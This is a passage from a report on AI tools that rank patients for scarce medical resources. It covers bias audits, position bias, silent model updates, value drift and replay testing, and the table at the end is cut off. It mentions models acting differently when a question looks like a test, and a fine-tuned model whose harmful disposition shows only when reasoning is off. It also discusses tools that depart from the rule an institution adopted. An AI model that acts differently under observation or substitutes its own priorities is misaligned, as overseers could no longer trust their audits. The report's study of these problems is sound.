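| Major donor | Not a donor | 32.0% |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 30.6% |
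| High-status job | Hourly or service worker | 30.5% |

If 100 Indigenous patients each competed for a place with an otherwise identical White patient, the model would choose about 81 of them, compared with about 50 in a lottery. The model also marked down every high-status job Gandhi and Balas tried, including surgeon, although it penalized surgeons less than chief executives or bankers. Gandhi and Balas point out that hospitals run by people often err the other way, giving donors and well-connected patients faster care.

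### Odds ratios and the patient listed first

Gandhi and Balas also report an odds ratio of 16.48 for Indigenous patients. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50 per cent chance is odds of 1 and an 80 per cent chance is odds of 4. The odds ratio is the number by which a detail multiplies the odds. Starting from a 50 per cent chance, multiplying by 16.48 gives odds of 16.48, or a 94 per cent chance. The outcome is then less than twice as likely as before, though the ratio is easy to misread as "16 times as likely".

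The table says 80.7 per cent rather than 94 because the model strongly favoured whoever came first. It chose Patient A in 76.6 per cent of all comparisons, and in up to 87.4 per cent in one scenario. Suppose that it would pick the first of two identical patients 90 per cent of the time. An Indigenous patient in first place starts with odds of 9, which rise to 148, a chance of 99 per cent. In second place the same patient starts with odds of one-ninth, which rise to 1.83, a chance of 65 per cent. The average is 82 per cent, close to the published figure. (The assumed 90 is higher than 76.6 because in the real comparisons other details often outweighed the order.)

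A model's preference for the first patient listed acts as a default rule for who gets the resource. If a hospital's software lists patients by arrival time, the model will partly apply first come, first served. If the software lists them alphabetically, the model will favor patients called Adams over patients called Young.

Balancing the order of candidates is good practice, but an audit that reports only the balanced average can completely miss a model's tendency to choose by position. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation*, asked three models to choose between a male and a female nurse with matching qualifications for home visits. On tasks that didn't involve intimate care, the models chose men exactly half the time because they chose Candidate A in all 288 cases,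 and the man was Candidate A in half of them. They had given both nurses the same score in 285 of those cases. The sample answer in the prompt was also A, so the models may have been copying it rather than favouring whoever came first.

### When the patients are not tied

The instructions in Gandhi and Balas's audit left the model nothing to decide by except the excluded details and the order. It couldn't recommend a lottery or refer the case to a doctor, whereas Hosseini and colleagues found that most newer models leave a tie to chance when they can. Gandhi and Balas accept that forcing a choice probably makes the effects look larger than they would be in a system that allowed ties.

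The 80.7 per cent figure could therefore come from a model that uses race only to break exact ties and otherwise always picks the sicker patient, or from one that would pass over a much sicker White patient.

The priority scores suggest that the model was doing more than breaking ties. On average, it scored Indigenous patients 16.9 points higher than White patients, and people with high-status jobs 16.7 points lower than hourly workers. The models in the nursing audit, by contrast, gave both patients the same score and then picked one. A hospital that sorted its waiting list by these scores would adopt the model's preferences even if it never asked the model to choose between two patients. Still, the model may have produced scores to fit its choices, since the chosen patient had the higher score 95.1 per cent of the time.

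*Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on a choice between two patients with unequal chances of successful treatment. Person A had an 85 per cent chance and Person B had either 82.5 or 78.75 per cent. Success would bring each about 20 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. The study asked each model how strongly it would favour each person, then asked again after adding one sentence, for instance that B came from a lower-income background and A did not.

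The extra sentence shifted the models' answers mainly when it mentioned one of a few details. Income, race and caring for a relative had some of the strongest effects. So social details can affect a recommendation even when one patient has better prospects. In 16 of 32 combinations of model and detail, the size of the effect differed significantly depending on whether the model could see its own first answer.

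The clinical gap was never more than 6.25 percentage points, so these cases don't show what a model would do with a large one. A more informative test would lower the favoured patient's chance of survival step by step until the model switched to the other patient. If the model switched after a one-point drop, race would be little more than a tie-breaker. If it switched only after a 20-point drop, it would be giving up one expected survivor for every five such choices, and a committee could compare that with its own rule.

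Order also seems to matter less when the content of the options clearly favors one of them. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer in a multiple-choice knowledge test between four positions. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 3.6 percentage points when it answered directly, and a DeepSeek model that reasoned at length before answering showed almost no effect. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points, even though the prompt told it to think step by step. A model with a negligible order effect in one language may therefore need a separate check in another.

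### Priority to the disadvantaged, or discrimination

Some readers will take Gandhi and Balas's results to show a model giving priority to disadvantaged people, because it favoured groups that have often had worse care and gave no special treatment to donors or the director's friends. This might even look like a correction to the earlier care-management algorithm, which ranked Black patients too low.

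The pattern only roughly fits that description. Under the instructions, all patients had equal need and prognosis, so none was worse off in the sense of faring worse without the resource. Priority would have to rest on disadvantage over a whole life or on a group's history. But the model slightly favored hourly workers over unemployed people. It ranked 90-year-olds below 60-year-olds, as a whole-life view would, but showed no significant preference for 30-year-olds over 60-year-olds. It also had almost no information about any patient's life, so it could only use the group label as a stand-in for personal disadvantage.

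Other readers will see discrimination, since a White hourly worker loses the place because of race to someone with the same job, illness and prospects. Gandhi and Balas note that ethical frameworks disagree about this. They are most concerned that the model made the trade-off without anyone specifying or reviewing it.

A hospital can recognize value drift here without deciding which side is right. If its rule forbids the use of race or donations, an effect in either direction breaks the rule. Under a ban on favours for donors, donating should make no difference, so a model breaks the ban whether it chooses major donors 32 per cent or 68 per cent of the time.

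The case is less obvious if the rule does not mention race. A rule that ranks patients by need and benefit gives no reason to prefer either of two equal patients, so an 81-to-19 split must come from some other rule. One could argue that ties are left to judgement, and that doctors have always broken them somehow. But doctors would differ among themselves, while this model repeated its usual choice in 92.9 per cent of identical prompts.

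A hospital that had chosen to prioritise disadvantaged groups would still need to check how much priority a model gave them. If the hospital had reserved three in ten places for patients from deprived districts, a model that gave Indigenous patients four out of five contested places would favour a disadvantaged group, as intended, but would not be following the hospital's rule.

Whether a detail is relevant can also depend on what the hospital is allocating. The instructions made clinical need equal but didn't mention money, and a fund manager's income is a sensible reason to give a financial support package to somebody else. A high-status job lowered a patient's odds the most in that scenario, with an odds ratio of 0.014 compared with 0.064 overall. But it also lowered them in the other six scenarios, including the one about specialist appointments.

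In the nursing audit, changing the patient from a woman to a man in intimate-care tasks led the models to switch from a female to a male nurse 57 times, and never from a male to a female nurse. Many patients would want a nurse of their own gender for such care, so an instruction to ignore gender would be too crude for these tasks.

A model can also treat a label as evidence of need. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reproduces explanations from a test in which models allocated appointments. In one case, a model ranked a transgender patient first for a mental health service on the grounds that transgender people often face extra difficulties. In another, a model ranked a trans man second for a gynaecology clinic on the grounds that the clinic probably focused on women, although the explanation acknowledged that he might need gynaecological care too. Both rankings relied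 on the same kind of guess, which helped one patient and hurt the other, and asking the patients about their needs would have given better evidence.

### More urgent, but fewer scans

A team led by Mahmud Omar had nine models assess 1,000 emergency department cases, one patient at a time, and repeated each case with 32 different patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai, the New York institution where the team works, reports in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) that the models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

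UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models were much more likely to send patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation. So Black patients tended to get higher priority in this study, as they did in Gandhi and Balas's.

Results conflict on how a patient's wealth affects a model's choice. Omar's team found that models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised low-income patients to have no further tests. This resembles the human favouritism towards the wealthy that gpt-5-chat-latest reversed.

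Differences between models may explain part of the conflict but not all of it, because a single model can show both patterns. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran 500 of these cases through GPT-5. For several marginalized groups, it assigned higher urgency but recommended advanced testing less often. A patient from one of these groups could therefore see a doctor sooner but not be sent for a scan.

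The type of decision probably matters too. A model choosing between two patients may compare who has had the easier life, but when it sees only one record, it may guess what such a patient usually gets. This is speculation, because no study here gives the same patients to the same model in both formats.

More care does not always benefit the patient. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, regardless of why the patient had come to the emergency department. An audit that counted each extra recommendation as a benefit would wrongly classify this as favourable treatment.

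Demographic labels can also have tiny effects. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave three models 705 dental X-rays with different race and sex labels. The labels shifted ratings such as urgency and invasiveness by less than 6 per cent of one step on the scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Black patients, and GPT-5.4 did so for Hispanic patients. The models agreed on the diagnosis little more often than chance, so a hospital's choice of model would affect patients far more than any label.

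The X-ray study also found that some models gave different results when the race and sex fields contained "Not stated" than when the fields were left out. An auditor testing how a model treats a patient of no stated race therefore has to decide which version to treat as neutral.

### The same patient in different words

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models with physicians. They took cases from medical exams, online health forums and other sources, and rewrote them by swapping the patient's gender, removing mentions of gender, or making the patient sound more emphatic or less certain. In one forum post, a person whose arms ache after sneezing asks "Should I be worried?!" and in the uncertain version isn't sure whether to be worried. Five models and a panel of ten physicians assessed whether the patient in each version should manage at home,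 come in, or have a test or referral. The researchers used the majority view of three physicians on the original text as the correct answer.

| | Change in accuracy after gender rewrites (points) | Change after all rewrites, where the physicians' majority held (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | −2.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | −2.2 | −3.5 |
| MedGemma | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | −10.4 | −13.0 |
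| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | −15.0 | −14.2 |

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive than physicians to changes that shouldn't matter. The last column is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it leaves out every case in which the physicians' majority answer changed. Those were between 9 and 27 per cent of cases, depending on the question and the rewrite, so leaving them out makes the physicians look steady almost by definition. Different physicians read each version, so some of those changes were ordinary disagreement. The gender column is a fairer comparison, where Llama was as steady as the physicians and only Qwen and DeepSeek were much less steady. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

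The restricted cases still show how wording can affect a model's answers when doctors see no reason to change their advice. GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient should come in fell from 96.0 to 86.6 per cent when the patient sounded uncertain. Hardly any allocation rules mention tone, because people don't think of ranking patients by it. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the text often made this worse. When appointments are scarce, an unnecessary visit can leave another patient without one.

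These results neither confirm nor contradict the preference for women that Gandhi and Balas found. Most models showed no significant gap in accuracy between cases originally about women and cases originally about men, though MedGemma was less accurate for women on whether the patient should come in. Qwen and DeepSeek often changed their answers when the patient's gender changed, but they didn't do consistently worse for one gender. Comparing only the average results for men and women would miss those changes, so a hospital also needs to count how many individual patients get a different answer when their gender is changed.

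## How a tool's priorities change after deployment and how to test for it

An audit describes a tool as it was on the day of the test. A hospital may use the tool for years, while the supplier updates the model, staff edit its instructions, and patients and treatments change. Any of these can make the tool stop following the adopted rule. There is good evidence that such changes happen, but little of it comes from decisions about who gets a scarce resource.

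### A new model under the old name

A hospital usually reaches a commercial language model by sending requests over the internet that name the model. Some names refer to one fixed version, called a snapshot. Others are aliases, which the supplier can point at a newer version at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell this kind of access. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently referred to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the model. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the company's safety reports.

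A tool's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, which used conversations with a simulated user who has delusional beliefs. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by roughly ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by about the same ratio. A different group ran the August test, which could account for some of the reversal, but ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed between the two tests.

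The closest evidence on medical priorities comes from the 50 dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues used. The usual recommendation changed in six of them between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Justice's share of the weights fell by more than half, but beneficence still had the largest share, so a hospital that checked only the top principle would have missed the change. But OpenAI announced the model change with a new name, and each dilemma asks what to recommend for a single patient. There is still no before-and-after test in which patients compete for the same bed or organ.

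Requesting a fixed snapshot helps, but the supplier can still change the software around the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a retest of one fixed version, which reasoned before answering in 59 per cent of runs in June and in all runs by August. By then, one of the biases studied had halved and another had not changed.

### Further training

Fine-tuning a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, often to suit it to a particular job, can change which patients it favours. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people about which of two patients should get a kidney. The models became much better at predicting those people's other decisions, with accuracy rising from 58 to 77 per cent in the best case. They chose the lighter drinker more often than before, and the patient with fewer dependents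 less often. When the examples included decisions to toss a coin, the models began to choose coin tosses too, but over 60 per cent of the models' coin tosses came in cases where the person had picked a patient.

The researchers wanted those changes, but *Fair Like Us?* (2026) describes a similar attempt that went wrong. After fine-tuning on 1,190 human judgments about whether allocations were fair, the model Phi-4-14B answered "yes" to every case. Its accuracy on some tasks still rose because most of the human answers were "yes". A hospital that checked only accuracy on those tasks could have approved a tool that no longer distinguished fair allocations from unfair ones.

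Most research on how training changes a model's values uses political opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use "value drift" to mean any shift in the values a model expresses during training, whether or not anyone adopted a rule. They found that the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, largely sets its values. The next stage teaches the model which of two answers people prefer, and usually changes its values little because the two answers tend to express similar ones. The choice of examples mattered a lot. One popular dataset raised a Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and another raised it by one.

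Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on mixtures of two groups' opinions, such as those of Democrats and Republicans. On the questions covered in training, the models' direct answers leaned further towards the larger group than the training data did. With one common method, a second round of training on balanced data left most of the lean in place. Nobody appears to have tested whether allocation tools behave the same way, but if they do, a supplier could not remove a preference for younger patients just by adding equal numbers of examples on each side.

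A change can also stay hidden until someone alters a setting. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even if three-quarters of the advice had been harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The test questions covered self-interest, accepting human control and harmful requests, not allocation. Still, hospitals that shorten a model's reasoning to save money may also change how it answers.

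### Edited prompts and retrieved documents

A hospital can change a tool's priorities without changing the model, by changing the prompt, which is the text that gives the model its instructions. Many systems automatically add documents to the prompt, such as a triage policy or earlier notes about the patient.

*Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* tested how adding a doctor's decisions to a model's prompt affects its agreement with that doctor. The doctor and three models from 2024 each chose which patient to see first in 200 pairs. The paper measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Adding the doctor's decisions on 100 other pairs raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.17 to 0.26, but lowered Gemini Advanced's from 0.23 to 0.14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.17 to 0.05. These are averages of only three runs,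 and the runs differed from each other by about as much as the averages changed.

Under another prompt, the models had to rank patients by the quality-adjusted life years at stake. GPT-4o then gave the same answers in all three runs for the first time, but its agreement with the doctor fell to 0.09. Staff who monitored only the tool's consistency would have recorded an improvement.

The tool can also stop matching the hospital's priorities when the hospital changes its rule. In a smaller test with 20 pairs, Claude matched the doctor perfectly. The doctor then changed the rule to put anyone with eye pain first. Claude's kappa fell to 0.31 and stayed there even with 81 examples in the prompt that followed the new rule.

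Added notes about a patient can matter as much as instructions. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients to test a model's estimates of how likely each was to need a ventilator. Including the model's own previous assessment raised its estimate for the same patient in the same condition by an average of 9.5 percentage points. If a hospital ranked patients by these estimates, someone with an earlier assessment on file would tend to rank above an equally ill new arrival. The study didn't rank patients, however, and the forecasts were barely better than chance with or without the earlier assessment. Direct evidence is missing on what happens when a hospital edits the allocation policy its software retrieves.

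### New patients and new treatments

A score's meaning can change even if its formula stays the same. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* points out that the original SOFA score is based on data from the 1990s. Doctors have since replaced some of the drugs that the score uses to grade circulation. For example, *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?* notes that norepinephrine and vasopressin have replaced low-dose dopamine. More patients also now get help with breathing without a tube in the windpipe. A patient with a score of 8 today may therefore have quite a different chance of survival from a patient with the same score in 1996.

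This doesn't always change who comes first. If better care halved everyone's risk of death, a ranking by risk would stay the same. The ranking goes wrong when risk falls more for some patients than for others, and a fixed cut-off can go wrong even when risk falls evenly.

*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* shows how easily a hospital could miss this kind of change. The model predicts which thyroid cancers will resist a standard treatment. It still ranked patients from a different area very well by risk, with an AUC close to 0.90, but only 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. If every prediction were too high by that proportion, a cut-off of 20 per cent would include patients whose real risk was about 12 per cent. The error arose when the model was applied to new patients rather than through the passage of time, but the AUC would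 not reveal it in either case because it measures only ranking.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* cites a sepsis-detection model whose alerts rose by 43 per cent early in the pandemic, as the mix of patients and symptoms changed. The model was then temporarily disabled. Nurses and doctors have limited attention to give to alerts, so this is close to an allocation problem. The article focuses mainly on "fairness drift", in which a model's accuracy declines more for some groups than for others. It is unknown how many patients would have gained or lost a ventilator because SOFA had become outdated.

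### Data that raise a patient's rank

People who use an allocation tool learn what raises a patient's priority. The best documented case is the American system for donor hearts, which went from three levels of urgency to six in October 2018. The new levels use a patient's treatment as one sign of how ill they are. A patient with a balloon pump in the aorta, which supports a failing heart for a short time, can qualify for the second-highest level. Stable patients with a long-term implanted pump dropped from the second-highest level to the fourth.

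Treatment changed quickly. Among high-urgency candidates who were not on ECMO, the share with a balloon pump rose from 12 to 42 per cent, according to *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* reports that doctors implanted significantly fewer long-term pumps. These figures don't show why doctors changed treatment, and some may have judged the balloon pump to be the better bridge to a transplant that would now come sooner. Deaths on the waiting list in this group fell from 19 to 7 per cent, and survival three years after transplant hardly changed. But if less ill patients now get balloon pumps, the pump is a less reliable sign of urgency than when the committee chose it.

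Exceptions are stronger evidence of drift. A transplant centre can ask a regional board to give a patient a higher level than the standard criteria allow because the patient's need is just as urgent. The 2018 policy was partly meant to reduce dependence on these requests, according to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*. Instead, they now account for about 30 to 40 per cent of listings, and boards approve more than 95 per cent of them, as *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports. Candidates with exceptions are significantly less likely to die waiting than those who meet the standard criteria. In practice, a patient's rank depends partly on whether their doctors ask for an exception, although the written rule ranks by urgency.

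A single entry can greatly change a patient's priority. The MELD score, which ranks patients for liver transplants in Germany and several other countries, uses three blood measurements, including creatinine. *Experiences from six years* explains that staff enter a creatinine of 4.0 mg/dl for anyone who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week. The standard formula multiplies the natural logarithm of creatinine by 9.57, so going from 1.0 to 4.0 adds about 13 points on a scale from 6 to 40. In 2012 and 2013, German investigators found that some liver programmes had reported dialysis that never took place.

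Language models that read doctors' notes would give staff a subtler way to influence a patient's priority. Changes in a patient's tone can alter a model's advice, so staff could learn which phrases get a patient seen sooner. There is no good evidence yet on whether they do.

### Cases on which the rules disagree

To catch changes in the tool, a hospital can write a fixed set of cases, record the answer its adopted rule gives for each, and run the tool on all of them whenever someone changes the model, prompt, retrieved documents, reasoning setting or scoring formula. Suppliers can make changes without notice, so the hospital should also run the cases on a regular schedule. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a similar process for any business that relies on a hosted model, including a gate that blocks an update until someone has reviewed the failures.

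The test cases must be ones where plausible rules disagree. Suppose the adopted rule is to save the most lives, and the hospital tests the tool with the invented ventilator patients. The tool should choose A over C, and B over A. A tool that ranks by survival on the ventilator would get the first pair wrong, and one that maximizes life-years or puts the sickest first would get the second pair wrong, so these two pairs are enough to detect a tool that follows any of those three rules. The hospital then needs many more cases that test the same disagreements with different numbers, diagnoses and ages.

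Ordinary cases are weak evidence of which rule a tool follows, because most rules agree on them. If two rules differ on 10 per cent of a hospital's patients, a tool following the wrong one still gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, so it looks like a good tool with a few errors. It has a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) of getting through a test of 20 ordinary cases without a mistake. On 20 cases where the two rules disagree, it would get every one wrong. Dickerson and colleagues found this pattern in models that closely matched people on clear-cut kidney cases but often did not on contested ones.

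Good test cases are hard to write. Chandak and colleagues sent 110 draft dilemmas to physicians, who rejected 60, often because the answer depended on clinical evidence rather than on a conflict of values. For a replay test, two people should separately work out the adopted rule's answer before they see the tool's. If they disagree, the rule is unclear and the committee should settle it.

### What 300 correct answers prove

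Suppose the tool gives the adopted rule's answer in all 300 cases. It could still depart from the rule occasionally and have been lucky. If its true rate of departure is *d*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *d*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *d* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *d*)^300 = 0.05, so *d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

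| Independent cases | Upper bound with no departures | Upper bound with one departure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

This bound holds only if the cases are independent. Kaplan writes each question in six wordings but counts all six as one, because a model's answers to them tend to agree. By that standard, 50 situations, each written in six wordings, count as 50 cases rather than 300, and the bound is 5.8 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

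The bound also covers only the kind of case the hospital sampled. Testing 300 adult ventilator cases gives no bound for children or for kidney allocation. The bound doesn't cover all adult ventilator patients either if their real records are longer and messier than the test cases. Some models also behave differently when a question looks like a test, so the test cases should look like the records staff use.

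### Repeats, order and two kinds of change

A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so the hospital should first run the test twice on an unchanged tool. When Chandak and colleagues did this with their dilemmas, about 3 per cent of answers differed from the model's usual answer. At that rate, a single run of 300 cases would include about nine such answers by chance.

Taking the majority answer from ten runs removes most of this noise, but it can also hide a departure from the rule that occurs in one run out of ten and gives one patient in ten the wrong answer. The hospital should therefore record the individual runs as well, unless it also takes a majority vote in daily use. Ten runs give a 65 per cent chance of catching such a departure, compared with 10 per cent for a single run. The ten runs still count as one case in the table above.

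Testers also need to run each pair in both orders and count a case as passed only when the tool picks the correct patient both times. Otherwise, if the correct patient were always listed first, a tool that always picked the first patient would get a perfect score. The same set can include counterfactual audits for details the rule excludes.

The hospital then needs two numbers. One is the departure rate, the share of cases in which the tool's answer differs from the adopted rule's. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines the other, the share of cases in which the new version's decision differs from the old version's:

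*D* = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)]

where *g*(*x*) is a version's decision on case *x*. A tool that has followed the wrong rule since its first day and hasn't changed has a *D* of zero, so only the departure rate can reveal its drift. But the departure rate can miss a change. If the old version was wrong on six of 300 cases and the new one is wrong on six others, the rate stays at 2 per cent while *D* is 4 per cent, and different patients now lose out.

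The hospital should break down both numbers by the rules each case distinguishes between, since an overall score can hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour, and two clearly changed while the combined score stayed the same. For reasoning models, the hospital should also run the test at every reasoning setting it might use.

When a tool's answer changes, it helps to know whether its forecast or its priorities changed. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) asked models for a probability and, separately, for a triage decision, then worked out which trade-off best explained the decisions. If missing an emergency is nine times as bad as an unnecessary urgent visit, the sensible cut-off for an urgent visit is a 10 per cent chance of an emergency, because 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.10. If it is four times as bad, the cut-off is 20 per cent. An updated model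 that gave the same probabilities but began sending home people with a 15 per cent chance of an emergency would have changed its priorities.

### Watching outcomes by group

Replaying fixed cases can't detect a change in the patients or in how staff enter data. A SOFA calculator will always give the same written case the same score, even if patients who score 8 now face a different risk. To detect these changes, the hospital has to follow real patients, as OPTN did when it monitored by blood type and found the fall in type O transplants.

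A basic report would compare predicted and actual deaths for each group at each priority level, and track how many patients from each group receive the resource. It should also track any entry that raises a patient's rank. In the heart system, the rise in balloon pumps was a reason to look more closely, and the lower death rate among candidates with exceptions raised doubts about whether they were as urgent as their level implied.

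Outcomes are incomplete evidence, however. No patient's record contains the gain from treatment, so a hospital whose rule depends on that gain can check only part of the calculation. Problems in small groups also take a long time to detect. If a hospital expects ten deaths in a group over a year, it will see 15 or more about one year in 12 by chance. While the hospital waits for stronger evidence, more patients go through a system that may be ranking them wrongly, so it should decide in advance what size of difference will trigger a review.

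## Making a tool follow the rule an institution has adopted

When a replay test shows that a tool has departed from the adopted rule, the obvious response is to make it follow the rule again. Some people might instead want it to follow the preferences of the public or the judgement of experienced doctors. The choice of target affects which repair makes sense, because a programmer can write an adopted rule into code but has to infer other people's preferences from examples.

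### Reasons that patients can read and contest

Norman Daniels and James Sabin made the best-known case for a publicly adopted rule in 1997. People disagree about who should come first, and probably always will, but they can still agree on a fair way to decide. Daniels and Sabin called their standard accountability for reasonableness, and *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* sets out its four conditions. Decision-makers must give reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, publish those reasons, let people appeal, and have a way to enforce the other three conditions.

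A tool that follows a different rule undermines these conditions. Suppose a hospital publishes its reasons for saving the most lives, but its tool ranks the invented ventilator patients by survival on the ventilator. B and C get the ventilators, and A doesn't, though A would have got one under the published rule. A's family can read the hospital's reasons, but they don't explain why A was denied a ventilator. If the family appeals, a reviewer who rechecks the tool's arithmetic will find no mistake. Patients are also treated unequally if a second hospital adopts the same rule and uses a tool that follows it, since A would get a ventilator there.

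*Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge*, which applies the approach to intensive care, notes that most guidelines concentrate instead on which principles or outcomes should have priority. The bioethicist Rid sees a practical problem in Daniels's wider theory of justice, which gives little guidance on allocation when resources are especially scarce and so leaves much to the process. A committee could meet all four conditions whether it chose to save the most lives or the most life-years. The argument therefore supports making the tool follow the committee's rule, but doesn't show which rule the committee should have chosen. It also gives little support to a rule that a few officials wrote in a hurry and never explained.

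### Asking the public

Kidney exchanges take patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them and match them so that each gets a kidney from another patient's donor. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), by a team led by Rachel Freedman, describes a way to let public opinion influence who is matched. The team asked people which facts about patients should count, had them choose between two invented patients at a time, and turned the choices into weights for the matching algorithm. Dickerson and colleagues later compared the answers of these same 289 people with those of language models.

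The democratic case for this is that the public donates the organs and usually pays for much of the care. But it assumes that people have settled preferences that a formula can capture. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney, and found that many did not have such preferences. Four changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of some decisions, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their minds.

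Ten of the 20 also used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum does not capture. For example, someone who thinks age should count only after 65 sees no difference between patients aged 30 and 50. A formula that subtracts the same number of points for every year of age would put the 30-year-old well ahead, which would misrepresent that view even if it never changed.

Averaging people's survey answers can also produce a rule that hardly anyone proposed. If half of the public would penalize heavy drinkers severely and the other half would ignore drinking, the average is a mild penalty. That might be a good compromise, but then its authority comes from a committee's decision to adopt it, not from the survey.

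Twenty interviews can't show how common these difficulties are, but they suggest using surveys to inform a committee, as OPTN did for the lung score, rather than feeding the results straight into a tool. Among the participants, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used carefully and with substantial human oversight.

Kohane has proposed a much larger effort, the Human Values Project, to collect triage decisions from professionals and the public around the world. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), the project would test language models against decisions made in places as different as the Indian countryside and American cities, and see whether developers can adjust the models to local values. Committees would have better evidence about what people choose, but would still have to decide which choices to endorse.

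### Leaving it to doctors

Professional judgement is most useful where nobody has written a rule. In one of Kohane's examples, a doctor has a single 30-minute appointment tomorrow and two patients who want it. One is a 58-year-old man with osteoporosis and high cholesterol, and the other is a 72-year-old man with diabetes and high blood sugar. Doctors make thousands of choices like this every day, and no committee could write a rule for each.

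Doctors' judgement, though, is hard to define as a general target for a tool. Chandak and colleagues found that physicians often disagree about the same case. They also cite research in which physicians' decisions differed from their stated values, so a developer can't simply ask doctors for their priorities and program those.

Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which kidney specialists put patients' health first and preferred to leave social questions to policymakers. This suggests it would be sensible for the committee to set the social priorities and for doctors to supply the prognosis and flag cases the rule did not foresee.

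### When the tool is fairer than the rule

Until 2020, Alabama's plan named severe intellectual disability as a reason to withhold a ventilator. A tool that ignored this part of the plan would have been better than one that followed it. There may be similar cases today. If a hospital followed majority opinion and ranked former drinkers lower for a kidney, most of the newer models that Hosseini and colleagues tested would depart from its rule, and one could reasonably prefer the models' choices.

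*From General Principles to Procedural Values* distinguishes between a decision that is right and one that is legitimate. We can accept a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial while believing that the jury got it wrong. Conversely, a tool can be right to depart from an unjust rule even if no one had the authority to make that decision.

That does not justify putting an unjust rule back into the tool. Doctors should not carry out a rule that breaks the law or treats disabled people's lives as worth less, whoever adopted it. But relying on the tool to be fairer than the rule is a poor way to protect patients, because nobody chose the improvement, the next version of the model may lose it, and the same tool may also depart from good rules. Alabama's decision to give up its plan protected patients whichever tool a hospital used.

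The adopted rule is the best one for the tool to follow, provided the committee can change it. When the tool departs from the rule, the hospital should consider whether the tool, the rule, or both are wrong.

### Let the model predict and let code rank

One way to make a tool follow a rule is to use the model only for predictions and rank patients with separate code. In the ventilator case, the model would estimate each patient's chance of survival with a ventilator, *p*, and without one, *q*. One line of code would then sort the patients by *p − q*. The committee can read that line, and if it later decides to maximize life-years, a programmer can multiply *p − q* by *L* without retraining the model.

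In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) built a system like this for telephone triage, in which a nurse decides whether a caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or only care at home. The system picks one of 314 guidelines, and GPT-5.2 answers the guideline's yes-or-no questions from the nurse's notes. Code then checks the answers from most to least urgent, and the first "yes" determines the advice. The researchers compared the system with simpler methods on 566 invented cases.

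| Method | Correct advice | Too urgent | Not urgent enough, or no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
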